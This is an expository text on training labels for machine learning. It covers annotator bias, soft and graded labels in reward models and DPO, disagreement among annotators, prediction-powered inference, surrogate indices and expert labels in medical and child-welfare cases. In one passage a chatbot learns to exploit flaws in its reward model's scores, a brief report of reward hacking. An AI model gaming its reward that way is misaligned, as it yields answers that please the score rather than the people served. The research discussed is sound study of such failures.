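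Confident language can bias annotators' preferences. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied how assertive the answers were and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted their judgments of whether an answer contained errors. Because annotators share this bias, adding more annotators or using soft labels would not remove it.

Reward models can also add their own biases. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers built to isolate particular stylistic features. The models' preferences conflicted with those of most people in 39.4% of the tests. A developer therefore has to check the trained model as well as its training labels.

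### When finer labels help

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024), Liu, Pan and colleagues study labels that let annotators express more than a yes-or-no choice. They note that Meta's annotators for the Llama 3 models rated each preferred answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". In training, Meta treated the first two ratings as the same and discarded comparisons with the other two.

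Liu and colleagues would keep all of them by turning each rating into a number, such as 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for "the same", and using it as *z* in the loss above. They assume only that the labels are right on average, meaning that for any pair of answers, the expected label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If that share is 80% and the available labels are 0, 0.5 and 1, annotators could meet this condition by giving a 1 60% of the time and a 0.5 the other 40%.

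As with the teacher labels that Menon and colleagues studied, every labelling scheme that meets this condition has the same expected loss, but some schemes make the loss noisier than others. Liu and colleagues call one scheme finer than another if its labels are averages of the coarser ones. For example, 0.75 is the average of hard labels drawn with a 75% chance of a 1. They prove that finer labels never have a higher Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter limit on how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. By this measure, exact probabilities are therefore at least as good as graded labels, which are at least as good as hard ones.

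To test the theorem, they trained two small language models, Llama (1 billion parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), as reward models. They changed only the number of label levels and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows the share of pairs each model ranked correctly, on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models.

| Labels | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
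|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 0.933 | 0.767 | 0.937 | 0.824 |
| Three levels | 0.936 | 0.802 | 0.938 | 0.858 |
| Five levels | 0.937 | 0.810 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Exact probabilities | 0.938 | 0.819 | 0.940 | 0.870 |

Finer labels made almost no difference on familiar data but helped on RewardBench. Most of the gain came from adding one option, "the same".

These labels all came from a reward model with 27 billion parameters, not from people. Liu and colleagues used its probabilities as the "exact" labels and drew the coarser labels at random so that their average matched those probabilities. The labels were therefore right on average by construction, with the larger model's probabilities treated as the truth. The experiment shows that less noisy copies of a teacher model's judgments train a better student, but not that people's graded ratings are right on average. Even the "exact" probabilities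 may not match people's preferences, since *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) recalibrated the same model against recorded preferences in case it was overconfident.

Human ratings can fail the condition even if every annotator is careful. Suppose everyone slightly prefers answer A and chooses "slightly better". The average label is 0.75, but 100% of people prefer A. The annotators reported how strongly they prefer A, while the condition concerns how many people prefer it. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the answer. This makes the number meaningful, but annotators must then predict other people's opinions, and they can all make the same mistake.

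The earlier break-even formula shows how much such a mistake can matter. If the true share is 75% and graded labels have a shared bias of 15 points and a random error of 10 points, unbiased hard labels give a better estimate after about eight comparisons of the same kind.

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. A model trained only on ties learned nothing, because giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. With no ties, the models had poor cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities, at 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma. Making a quarter of the pairs ties reduced these figures to 0.33 and 0.60. Accuracy on the same dataset rose by about one percentage point, and accuracy on RewardBench changed little for Llama. Ties mainly seem to stop the model from making the gaps between answers' scores too large.

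### One label each for many pairs, or several for a few

With a fixed number of labels, a developer can collect ten for each pair of answers or one each for ten times as many pairs. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) compared these options using 5,000 pairs with ten labels each and 50,000 pairs with one. They trained language models to state the share of people who would prefer the second answer. They used the ten-label pairs to teach the models to reproduce the observed share, and the single-label pairs for reinforcement learning with a proper score as the reward.

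With the Brier score as the reward, training on single labels gave a smaller mean squared gap between the predicted and observed shares than training on ten labels per pair: 0.076 compared with 0.097 for one model, and 0.089 compared with 0.114 for a second. With a logarithmic reward, the single labels had little or no advantage. The two approaches also used different training methods, so the difference in results can't be attributed entirely to the number of pairs. One AI system, Gemini 2.5 Flash, simulated all the annotators by answering in randomly chosen personas, and real people may differ from one another in ways that those personas did not.

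### Soft labels in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the chatbot's own probabilities as scores. If π is the chatbot's current probability of writing an answer and π₀ its probability before training, the gap between answers A and B is

h = β ln[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β ln[π(B)/π₀(B)].

The chatbot's implied probability that A is better is ρ = σ(h), which starts at 50%. In conservative DPO, a developer puts *h* and a soft label z into the cross-entropy loss above. Training then pushes the chatbot toward A in proportion to z − ρ, which falls to zero when the implied probability matches the label.

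Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use the label differently. They take A as the answer with the higher probability, multiply the gap h by 2z − 1, and apply the ordinary loss for hard labels, −ln σ((2z − 1)h). The force toward A is then (2z − 1)(1 − ρ′), where ρ′ is σ((2z − 1)h). The table compares the forces for a label of 75%, omitting the factor β that all three methods share.

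| Chatbot's implied probability | Hard-label DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.13 |

At the start, both soft-label methods push half as hard as hard-label DPO. Conservative DPO stops when the chatbot's implied probability reaches 75% and pushes back if it goes higher. Geometric averaging keeps pushing toward A past that point, because its loss continues to fall as the gap grows. It uses the soft label as a weight on each pair, so it ignores a pair labeled 50%, which has zero weight, whereas conservative DPO pulls that pair's gap back to zero.

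Exaggerating a label from 75% to 90% therefore doubles the gap that training aims for with plain cross-entropy. With geometric averaging, it makes the pair count 1.6 times as much at the start of training, but the chatbot moves toward the same answer either way.

Furuta and colleagues argue that matching preference probabilities does not always produce good text. Their example has 100 possible actions with steadily rising rewards, and training data concentrated around two of them. Conservative DPO learned the preferences accurately, but its final policy's most likely action had a low reward because low-reward actions were common in the data. The other two methods favoured high-reward actions. A smaller β would also have moved the conservative DPO model toward high-reward actions, so the example doesn't show that accurate probabilities are a poor basis for choosing answers.

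They found the same pattern with language models. On a dataset of plans for everyday activities, they measured how often each chatbot's plan beat one by PaLM 2-L, a larger model. The chatbot trained with geometric averaging won 85.5% of comparisons, compared with 83.2% for hard-label DPO and 76.0% for conservative DPO. Against plans by GPT-4, the figures were 72.4%, 66.2% and 35.7%. Yet conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two plans was labelled as better.

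PaLM 2-L both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure only how often one AI model chose each method's outputs. If the labels were biased toward long plans, a method that optimized more strongly for the labels would have learned more of that bias and scored higher. Conservative DPO may be the safer choice for a developer who distrusts the labels, because it stops adjusting the chatbot once the chatbot matches them.

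### Pairs on which annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined individual annotators' choices in two datasets. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000, each judged by three to five. After setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, they found that annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

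They read samples of these pairs to find out why annotators disagreed. Length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For instance, when someone asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. Formatting was a factor in 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2, an ambiguous request in 20% and 22%, and errors in an answer in 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes, but most disagreements came from differences in taste or interpretation.

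Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley–Terry reward models with 8 billion parameters and tested them on held-out pairs. The models favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. This was expected for models trained on majority votes, which turn a 3–1 split into a hard label, but it also happened when the researchers trained on every annotator's choice, which is equivalent to using vote shares as soft labels. Training on every choice made the model less confident in general, but didn't teach it which pairs divide people. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability it gave its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67%.

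They measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, using a small gap between scores as the sign of a split. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes had an AUC of 0.458, and the one trained on all choices had 0.438. In theory, soft labels let a reward model represent disagreement, because a label of 50% should produce a gap of zero, but this assumes the model has enough data to learn how people split on every kind of pair. These models had only thousands of pairs and had to predict from the text alone which ones people would disagree about.

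### Predicting a variance as well as a mean

A Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only through a smaller gap, so a divisive answer looks the same as one of middling quality. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed predicting a whole distribution of scores for each answer in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). In the simplest version, the scores that different people would give an answer follow a normal distribution with mean *r* and standard deviation *s*. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the two answers' scores are independent, the probability that a person prefers A is

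Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)).

Zhang and colleagues trained a model of this kind to predict how many annotators would call an answer slightly better, significantly better or tied. It chose the preferred answer as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did. Its AUC for detecting splits between annotators on MultiPref was 0.615, which is better than chance. But given one pair of answers that annotators split on and one that they agreed on, it still ranks the two pairs in the wrong order almost four times in ten.

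Comparisons alone cannot determine the size of the variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. For example, a 75% preference fits a gap of 0.67 between the means with a combined standard deviation of 1, or a gap of 6.7 with a combined standard deviation of 10.

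They solve this by adding two labels for each answer, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If the shares of people who place it above the two thresholds are q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)) and r = τ₁ + s Φ⁻¹(q₁).

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 90% of people rate an answer above the low threshold and 30% rate it above the high one, its mean is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 1.1. If the shares for a second answer are 64% and 44%, its mean is almost the same, 0.41, but its standard deviation is 3.9 because people disagree much more about it.

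The table shows the RewardBench accuracy of 3-billion-parameter models that Fang and colleagues trained on two datasets. The last row covers three versions of their method.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority vote | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and variance, comparisons only | 73.2% | 78.7% |
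| Mean and variance, with threshold labels | 78.4–82.1% | 79.9–83.8% |

Predicting a variance helped little without the threshold labels. Adding these labels raised accuracy, but they came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information these stronger AI systems provided rather than from predicting variance. Soft labels also did worse than majority votes on MultiPref, so they don't always improve accuracy.

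The reward models differed more when Fang and colleagues used them to train a small chatbot and graded its answers with a separate reward model. The quality of its answers soon fell when it was trained with the majority-vote model or the comparisons-only variance model, because it learned to exploit flaws in the scores. The models with threshold labels gave stable results. Fang and colleagues also found that subtracting a multiple of *s* from the mean score, which penalizes divisive answers, helped when choosing the best of several answers.

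Penalizing variance can improve safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Answers to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training tend to do well on one standard and badly on the other, so the penalty made the model much less likely to prefer the harmful ones. But it could also suppress an answer that a minority needs and most people dislike.

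Disagreement among people also differs from uncertainty due to a lack of data, because more labels reduce only the latter. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to estimate this uncertainty, such as training several reward models and measuring how much their scores vary. It finds that the model's size and starting point matter most.

### What an even split should teach

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that an even split among annotators choosing between two answers can arise in at least three ways. Each annotator may have an unsteady preference and choose almost at random, they may belong to two groups with firm and opposite views, or they may consider the answers tied and pick one only because the form requires it. If annotators are anonymous and must choose an answer, no amount of data can distinguish these cases.

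Asking the same people twice identifies the two groups. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement, τ, as the variance between people in their average choice, with choices coded as +1 and −1. They prove that

τ = 2 × (chance that two different people disagree − chance that one person gives two different answers).

With an even split, two people disagree half the time. τ is 0 if people also contradict themselves half the time, 0.6 if they do so 20% of the time, and 1 if they never do, in which case the split consists entirely of firm opposing views. Letting people abstain or declare a tie then shows how many have no preference.

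The formula assumes that someone's second answer does not depend on remembering the first. If people repeat an answer from memory, disagreement would look more persistent than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels per question. Few developers can afford that many labels, but they can average the two disagreement rates over many similar pairs.

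If people are indifferent between two answers, the model should learn a gap of zero, which leaves the chatbot free to give either one. But if two groups prefer different answers, a gap of zero gives the chatbot no way to learn which answer suits which user. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of the users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, which does serious harm to the students who need it. If the model were given the user's income, or the chatbot asked about it, the single mixed label could be split into two nearly unanimous ones.

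Even an exact vote share doesn't measure how much each person cares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of people value one answer at 0.5 and another at 1, while the other 10% value them at 0.5 and −10 because the second answer offends them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the second answer 56% of the time, so the reward model scores it higher. Its average value is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the first. The label is right by Liu and colleagues' condition, but it trains the chatbot to give the answer with the lower average value.

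The ranking can also depend on which other answers are in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when a Bradley–Terry model learns from a mixed population, it ranks answers by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. Adding a third answer that is nobody's favourite can therefore reverse the order of the first two, if the lower-ranked one beats the third by a wider margin.

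Developers can also preserve disagreement among annotators by training several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) chooses a small set of models and gives each a weight, so that the total weight of the models scoring an answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer the longer of two answers, models with 60% of the total weight should score it higher. A developer can then train one chatbot on each reward model and either let users choose a chatbot or show them several answers. Sets of two to four models matched annotators' shares better than the best possible single model that always picks one side. However, the models need not correspond to real groups of people, because infinitely many combinations of preferences produce the same shares.

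None of these methods is suited to disagreements about facts. If half of the annotators prefer an answer because they missed an error in it, a label of 50% accurately reflects their opinions but trains the model to treat the error as a matter of taste. For these pairs, a developer should have someone check the fact and use the result as the label instead of the vote share.

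## Checking for inherited bias with the outcomes that are known

Most developers who train on expert judgments also have some cases with known outcomes. These may be too few to train a model, but developers can use them to measure how far the judgments are from the truth and then correct the labels or the model.

### The steps of an audit

1. Set the resolved cases aside before training, and have the experts judge them alongside unresolved ones without knowing how any of them ended.
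2. Compare the average judgment with the average outcome, first for all the resolved cases and then for groups chosen in advance, such as older and younger patients.
3. Use the differences to fit a correction.
4. Apply the correction and retrain the model.
5. Test the new model on cases that resolved later.

Choosing the groups in advance guards against false alarms. A developer who tests 20 groups at the usual 5% significance level will, on average, find an apparent bias in one of them even if the experts have none. The last step needs new cases because the correction partly fits chance patterns in the old ones, and treatments and patients change.

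Suppose experts gave 300 patients an average 15% chance of recovery, and 30 of them recovered. The experts were 5 percentage points too optimistic on average. If their judgments also vary at random by 10 points, the 95% confidence interval for the bias runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points. The developer can be fairly sure that the experts are too optimistic, but can't tell whether to subtract 2 points or 8.

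### How many resolved cases an audit needs

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the standard formula for the number of cases needed to detect a difference Δ in an average:

n ≥ σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ².

Here σ² is the variance of a single case, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 10% of patients recover, the outcome has a variance of 0.09, and detecting a 5-point bias takes 283 resolved cases, about 28 of them recoveries. Random variation of 10 points in the judgments raises the number to 314. Without that variation, detecting a 10-point bias takes 71 cases and detecting a 2-point bias takes 1,766.

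In the earlier break-even example, which had the same base rate and bias, outcomes became better labels than judgments after 32 patients. An audit of 32 patients has about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the bias. Outcomes can therefore become the better labels long before a developer has enough of them to prove that the judgments are biased, and a small audit that finds no bias is weak evidence that the experts are unbiased.

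Checking for bias in each group separately takes more cases. Detecting a 5-point bias in each of four groups takes 283 cases per group, or 1,132 in total. Detecting a 5-point difference in experts' bias between two groups takes 566 cases per group, because both averages are uncertain.

### Recalibration

Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the frequency observed when experts stated it. With many resolved cases, a developer can sort them by stated probability, calculate how often the event happened in each range, and draw a curve through the results. In the pneumonia study described earlier, the curve would turn "nearly 90%" into about 20%. With fewer cases, a common choice is Platt scaling, which has only two numbers to fit. If *p* is the stated probability and *q* the corrected one,

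ln(q/(1 − q)) = a + c × ln(p/(1 − p)).

Changing *a* moves every probability up or down, and a value of *c* below 1 makes them less extreme. For example, a = 0 and c = 0.5 turn 90% into 75% and 10% into 25%.

A single curve cannot correct a bias that depends on the case. Suppose experts give a 30% chance of recovery to 100 younger patients, of whom 45 recover, and to 100 older patients, of whom 15 recover. Overall, 30% recover, so the curve leaves the estimate at 30%, which is too low for the younger patients and too high for the older ones. The developer needs a separate curve for each age group or an extra term for age in the equation, and either requires enough resolved cases to fit. An increasing curve also keeps probabilities in the same order, so it can't help when experts rank patients wrongly.

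Recalibrating the labels before retraining can even make a good model worse. Suppose half of the patients have a 20% chance of recovery and half have a 40% chance, and doctors' estimates are correct on average but each is randomly 10 points too high or too low. A model trained on these estimates learns the correct 20% and 40%. Patients given 10% all belong to the first group, so 20% of them recover. Those given 50% all belong to the second, so 40% recover, and those given 30% are an even mixture, so 30% recover. Recalibration therefore changes 10% to 20% and 50% to 40%, and leaves 30% unchanged. A model trained on the recalibrated labels learns 25% and 35%, which are too close together.

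The curve corrects for random error that training would have averaged out anyway. To avoid this, a developer can train on the original judgments and fit the curve to the model's predictions for resolved cases. Subtracting a group's average error from each of its labels is also safe, because it moves the group's average by the same amount.

### Radiologists' grades and patients' pain

Knee osteoarthritis provides a real example of a bias that no single curve can correct. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, but among patients with the same grade, Black patients report more pain on average than white patients. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning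 in pain research*, the training data contained 25,049 observations from 2,877 people, and the network also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

The radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the racial difference in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43%. The X-rays therefore contained signs related to pain that the grades left out. Detecting those signs would not have helped a model trained only to reproduce the grades. A curve fitted from grades to pain could not use them either, because it gives every patient with the same grade the same prediction.

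*Machine learning as an adjunct to expert observation* examined 359 people in their seventies in Hertfordshire, England. Clinicians' grades separated those with pain or impaired movement from the rest with an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.70. Among women, a neural network that assigned the same kind of grade did about as well as the clinicians.

Pain can also have causes outside the knee, so pain scores are not simply more accurate grades. A surgeon who wants to know how much cartilage remains would still need the grade.

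### Combining a few outcomes with many judgments

Prediction-powered inference is a method for estimating an average from many predictions and a few known outcomes. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, designed it for the predictions of machine-learning models, but it works in the same way with expert judgments:

estimate = average judgment on unresolved cases + average of (outcome − judgment) on resolved cases.

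Suppose experts give 10,000 unresolved patients an average 15% chance of recovery. They give 300 resolved patients an average of 14%, and 9% of those recover. The experts overestimated recovery by 5 points on average, so the corrected estimate for the unresolved patients is 10%. Using only the outcomes would give 9%, which is too low if the resolved patients were slightly sicker than the rest, as the judgments suggest.

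The method doesn't require the judgments to be accurate. A constant bias cancels out, however large it is, because it affects both terms equally. In the mixtures of judgments and outcomes described earlier, part of the bias remained. What matters here is how well the judgments track differences between cases. With *N* unresolved and *n* resolved cases, the variance of the estimate is

(variance of the judgments)/N + (variance of outcome − judgment)/n.

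If the judgments are mostly noise, the second term can be larger than the variance from using outcomes alone. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by giving the judgments a weight λ:

estimate = average outcome + λ × (average judgment on unresolved cases − average judgment on resolved cases).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judgments, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. Chen and colleagues show that, when there are many unresolved cases, using the best λ reduces the number of outcomes needed by a fraction R², the squared correlation between judgments and outcomes. In their blood pressure example, predictions with an R² of 0.26 reduced the number of measurements needed from 187 to 142.

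When an event is rare, using a model only slightly reduces the number of confirmed outcomes needed. In a collection of skin photographs, 1.8% showed melanoma. The best of three models had an AUC of 0.83, but it reduced the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. To see why, suppose a model flags a tenth of the photographs, and 10% of those show melanoma, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The flags would be useful for screening, but they would explain only 4% of the variance in whether a photograph shows melanoma (R²).

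The same idea can correct a trained model. In logistic regression with λ = 1, the fitted model satisfies the following equation for every input *x*:

average of (x × prediction) = average of (x × judgment) + average over resolved cases of x × (outcome − judgment).

The first two averages are over unresolved cases. If one input records whether a patient is elderly, the equation corrects the experts' average error about elderly patients, but not an error that depends on a combination of inputs the model can't represent. Each additional input adds another correction to estimate from the same few outcomes.

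Prediction-powered inference assumes that the resolved cases are a random sample and that nobody used their outcomes to produce the judgments. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that when the same cases are used both to train a prediction model and to correct it, the measured errors are too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, solve this by splitting the resolved cases into parts. For each part, they train a model on the other parts and measure its error on the part left out.

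Having few positive outcomes also makes the method's intervals less reliable. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) tested the method on 30,000 users from an online advertising experiment in which purchases were rare. Intervals that should have contained the true effect 95% of the time did so only 85% of the time.

### Early results as labels

When outcomes are late, early results can sometimes replace an expert's guess. A surrogate index predicts the final outcome *Y* from early results *S* and other information *X*, using older cases in which all of these are known:

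index(S, X) = E[Y | S, X].

Suppose 60% of past patients who could follow instructions within a week of cardiac arrest were living at home six months later, compared with 10% of the others. A developer can then label each new patient 0.6 or 0.1 after one week, without waiting six months or asking a doctor.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed the method to estimate the effects of treatments and policies. If a new drug raises the share of patients who follow instructions within a week from 30% to 40%, the index implies that it raises long-term recovery by 0.10 × (0.6 − 0.1), or 5 points. This requires three assumptions:

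- Patients who receive the drug are otherwise comparable to those who don't, as in a randomized trial.
- The early results capture everything the drug does for long-term recovery.
- The early results predict recovery in new patients as they did in old ones.

A developer who only wants labels for a forecasting model needs just the third assumption, if the new patients receive the same care as the old ones. The other two matter when the model must predict the effect of a new treatment or policy. Athey and colleagues prove that researchers cannot test the assumptions if they have not observed the treatment and the final outcome in the same people.

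They illustrate the danger with advertising. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked on them often bought the product, so clicks predict purchases. A misleading advertisement can then attract many clicks and score well on the index without selling anything. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website as a second early result reduces the error.

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a job-training programme in California for which they had nine years of results. They set aside the long-term results for one site, Riverside, and built the index from three other sites. Their estimate for Riverside used only its first six quarters of results, but came close to the programme's real long-term effect on employment there. Its standard error was 35% smaller than when they used the long-term results. The test favoured the index because all four sites belonged to the same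 state programme.

The index did much worse in one of Chen's tests, which used a retailer's experiment with marketing emails to 64,000 customers. Its estimate of the emails' effect on purchases was off by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. Chen also tried to detect the problem by comparing the index with an estimate from prediction-powered inference, but the comparison detected it in only 11% of random splits of the data. This check can therefore miss violations of the assumptions that are large enough to make the estimate unusable.

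Technology companies use surrogate indices to decide after short experiments whether to launch new features. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that at Netflix, the index led to the same statistical conclusion as two-month results about 95% of the time. But most of the two-month results were not significant, so a high rate of agreement was easy to reach. The index identified only 65% of the improvements that the two-month results supported, and the two-month results did not support 21% of the improvements it identified.

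Early results can also be the opposite of later ones. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who considered such reversals rare but could name several. When Facebook weakened its clickbait filters for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. A model trained on the one-month results would have learned that weaker filters increase activity.

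### When the resolved cases are not typical

The cases that resolve first are often unusual, and so are those that resolve only because of someone's decision. To correct for this, a developer can weight each resolved case by 1 divided by its chance of resolving, estimated from the records. For example, if 80% of patients with mild injuries and 20% of those with severe injuries have known outcomes, the weights are 1.25 and 5. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of resolving and the records include everything that affects both the outcome and whether anyone observes it. If doctors always withdraw treatment from patients with a certain scan result, none of those patients has a known outcome with continued treatment, so weighting can't correct for their absence.

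An audit can be misleading when the experts' judgments determined which cases have known outcomes. Suppose every patient has a 20% chance of recovery, but random error leads doctors to say 10% for half of them and 30% for the rest. The doctors withdraw treatment from the patients they rated at 10%, so outcomes are known only for those rated at 30%, and 20% of those patients recover. The doctors appear to be 10 points too optimistic. If a developer subtracts 10 points from every label, the patients whose treatment was withdrawn get a label of 0%, although their true chance was 20%. Using judgments from experts who took no part in the treatment decisions avoids this problem if their random errors differ from those of the treating doctors.

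The most reliable solution is to choose cases for follow-up at random, as in the payment scheme described earlier. If that is impossible, differences between doctors may help. When patients are assigned to doctors by rota and one doctor continues treatment much longer than the others, that doctor's patients provide evidence about people the others would have stopped treating.

### Learning from experts where they agree

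Sometimes the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what matters. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate, with help from a model that predicts whether authorities will remove the child from home. But many children who are not removed are still at risk and need help. The outcome is also missing whenever a call worker decides not to investigate.

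*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) proposes two kinds of labels. If call workers would consistently make the same decision about a case, the label is their decision, and otherwise it is the recorded outcome. This provides labels even for the kinds of calls that workers never investigate.

Only one worker handles each call, so the researchers had to estimate agreement among workers indirectly. They trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and selected the calls where it gave one decision a probability of at least 95%. They then calculated how each prediction would change if one worker's decisions counted slightly more, and dropped calls whose predictions depended mainly on a few workers.

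De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that the combined labels are at least as accurate as the recorded outcomes if the experts' decisions are at least as accurate as those outcomes in the cases where the experts agree. Nobody can check this condition from the data, because it depends on the true risk, which is not recorded.

The method was tested in simulations based on emergency-department records, in which 20 artificial experts decided which patients needed priority. The table shows the AUC for identifying those patients.

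| What the experts do | Outcomes only | Experts' decisions only | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge some patients very accurately and the rest at random | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

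The first row favours the method because the simulated experts are almost always right when they agree. In the next two rows, the experts are prejudiced, but not consistently enough to reach the 95% threshold, so the method mostly ignores their prejudice. In the last row, they all share an absolute prejudice, which the method treats as expertise, and the model becomes much worse than one trained on outcomes alone.

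The real data covered 46,544 calls from 2010 to 2014. The model with combined labels was better than a model trained only on removals at identifying cases in which a social worker later confirmed the report or the family received services. It was about as good at predicting removals. The researchers could check this only for calls that workers had investigated. A social worker's confirmation is also a judgment, so if social workers and call workers share a prejudice, a model that learned it could score better on this test.

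De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the combined labels change the share of each group that the model selects, because a large change can be a warning sign of prejudice. The gap between women's and men's selection rates moved by 59 percentage points in the simulation where every expert turned away all women, and by 10 to 21 points in the simulations with less absolute prejudice. In the real data, 50.0% of the calls that the combined model ranked in its top quarter involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% for the outcome model and 40.5% of all calls. The combined labels changed the outcome model's share little, but this does not show whether the gap between that share and the share of all calls reflects real risk or prejudice.

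### Ten ways to label the same patients

In the cardiac-arrest study, Schoeffer and colleagues compared ten ways of handling the 1,650 patients whose treatment doctors had withdrawn, including two versions of learning from experts where they agree. They trained a model with each method, tested it on patients with known outcomes, and counted how many of the 1,650 patients it put at or below the 1% threshold for continuing treatment. The table shows seven of the ten methods.

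| Treatment of the unknown outcomes | AUC on known outcomes | Patients given 1% or less |
|---|---|---|
| Leave these patients out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient with a known outcome | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Average three experts' estimates | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the most optimistic expert | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use experts only if all three are on the same side of 1% | 0.926 | 10.9% |
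| Use experts only if all three say 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |

All ten models had an AUC between 0.921 and 0.927 on the known outcomes, so an audit would not have found a meaningful difference between them. But the share of patients with predictions at or below the threshold ranged from 0.6% to 52.0% across the models. For 323 of the 1,650 patients, at least one model predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, one model predicted a chance of over 70% and another predicted less than 5%.

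Part of the difference may come from the researchers converting each expert rating to the top of its range, so "above 1% and up to 5%" became 5%. This made the expert labels more optimistic than the midpoints would have been, which matters a great deal near a 1% threshold.

Recalibration cannot settle which model is right, because these patients have no known outcomes to fit a curve to, and the models also rank the patients differently. Seventy-four patients were in the bottom third for one model and the top third for another.

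Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that developers in this position train models with several labelling methods and report how much the predictions differ for cases with unknown outcomes. They also suggest predicting something developers can check, such as how experts have assessed similar patients. A doctor could then use the prediction as a second opinion, without mistaking it for a measured recovery rate.

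## Supervising AI systems that know more than the experts

Most of the experts described so far knew at least as much as the model they were training. When the model knows more, expert judgments can fail as labels in another way. A model trained on experts' probabilities learns to predict what the experts will say, including their mistakes, even when it has the information to avoid them.

### Predicting the judge and predicting the truth

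Suppose reviewers check 100 computer programs. Eighty are correct, 15 have an obvious fault that the reviewers catch, and five have a subtle fault that they miss, so they approve 85.

A model that can recognize only obvious faults cannot tell the five bad programs from the 80 good ones. It learns to give all 85 a 100% chance of approval. Given what the model can detect, each has a 94% chance of being correct, so the predicted chance of approval is close to the chance that the program is correct.

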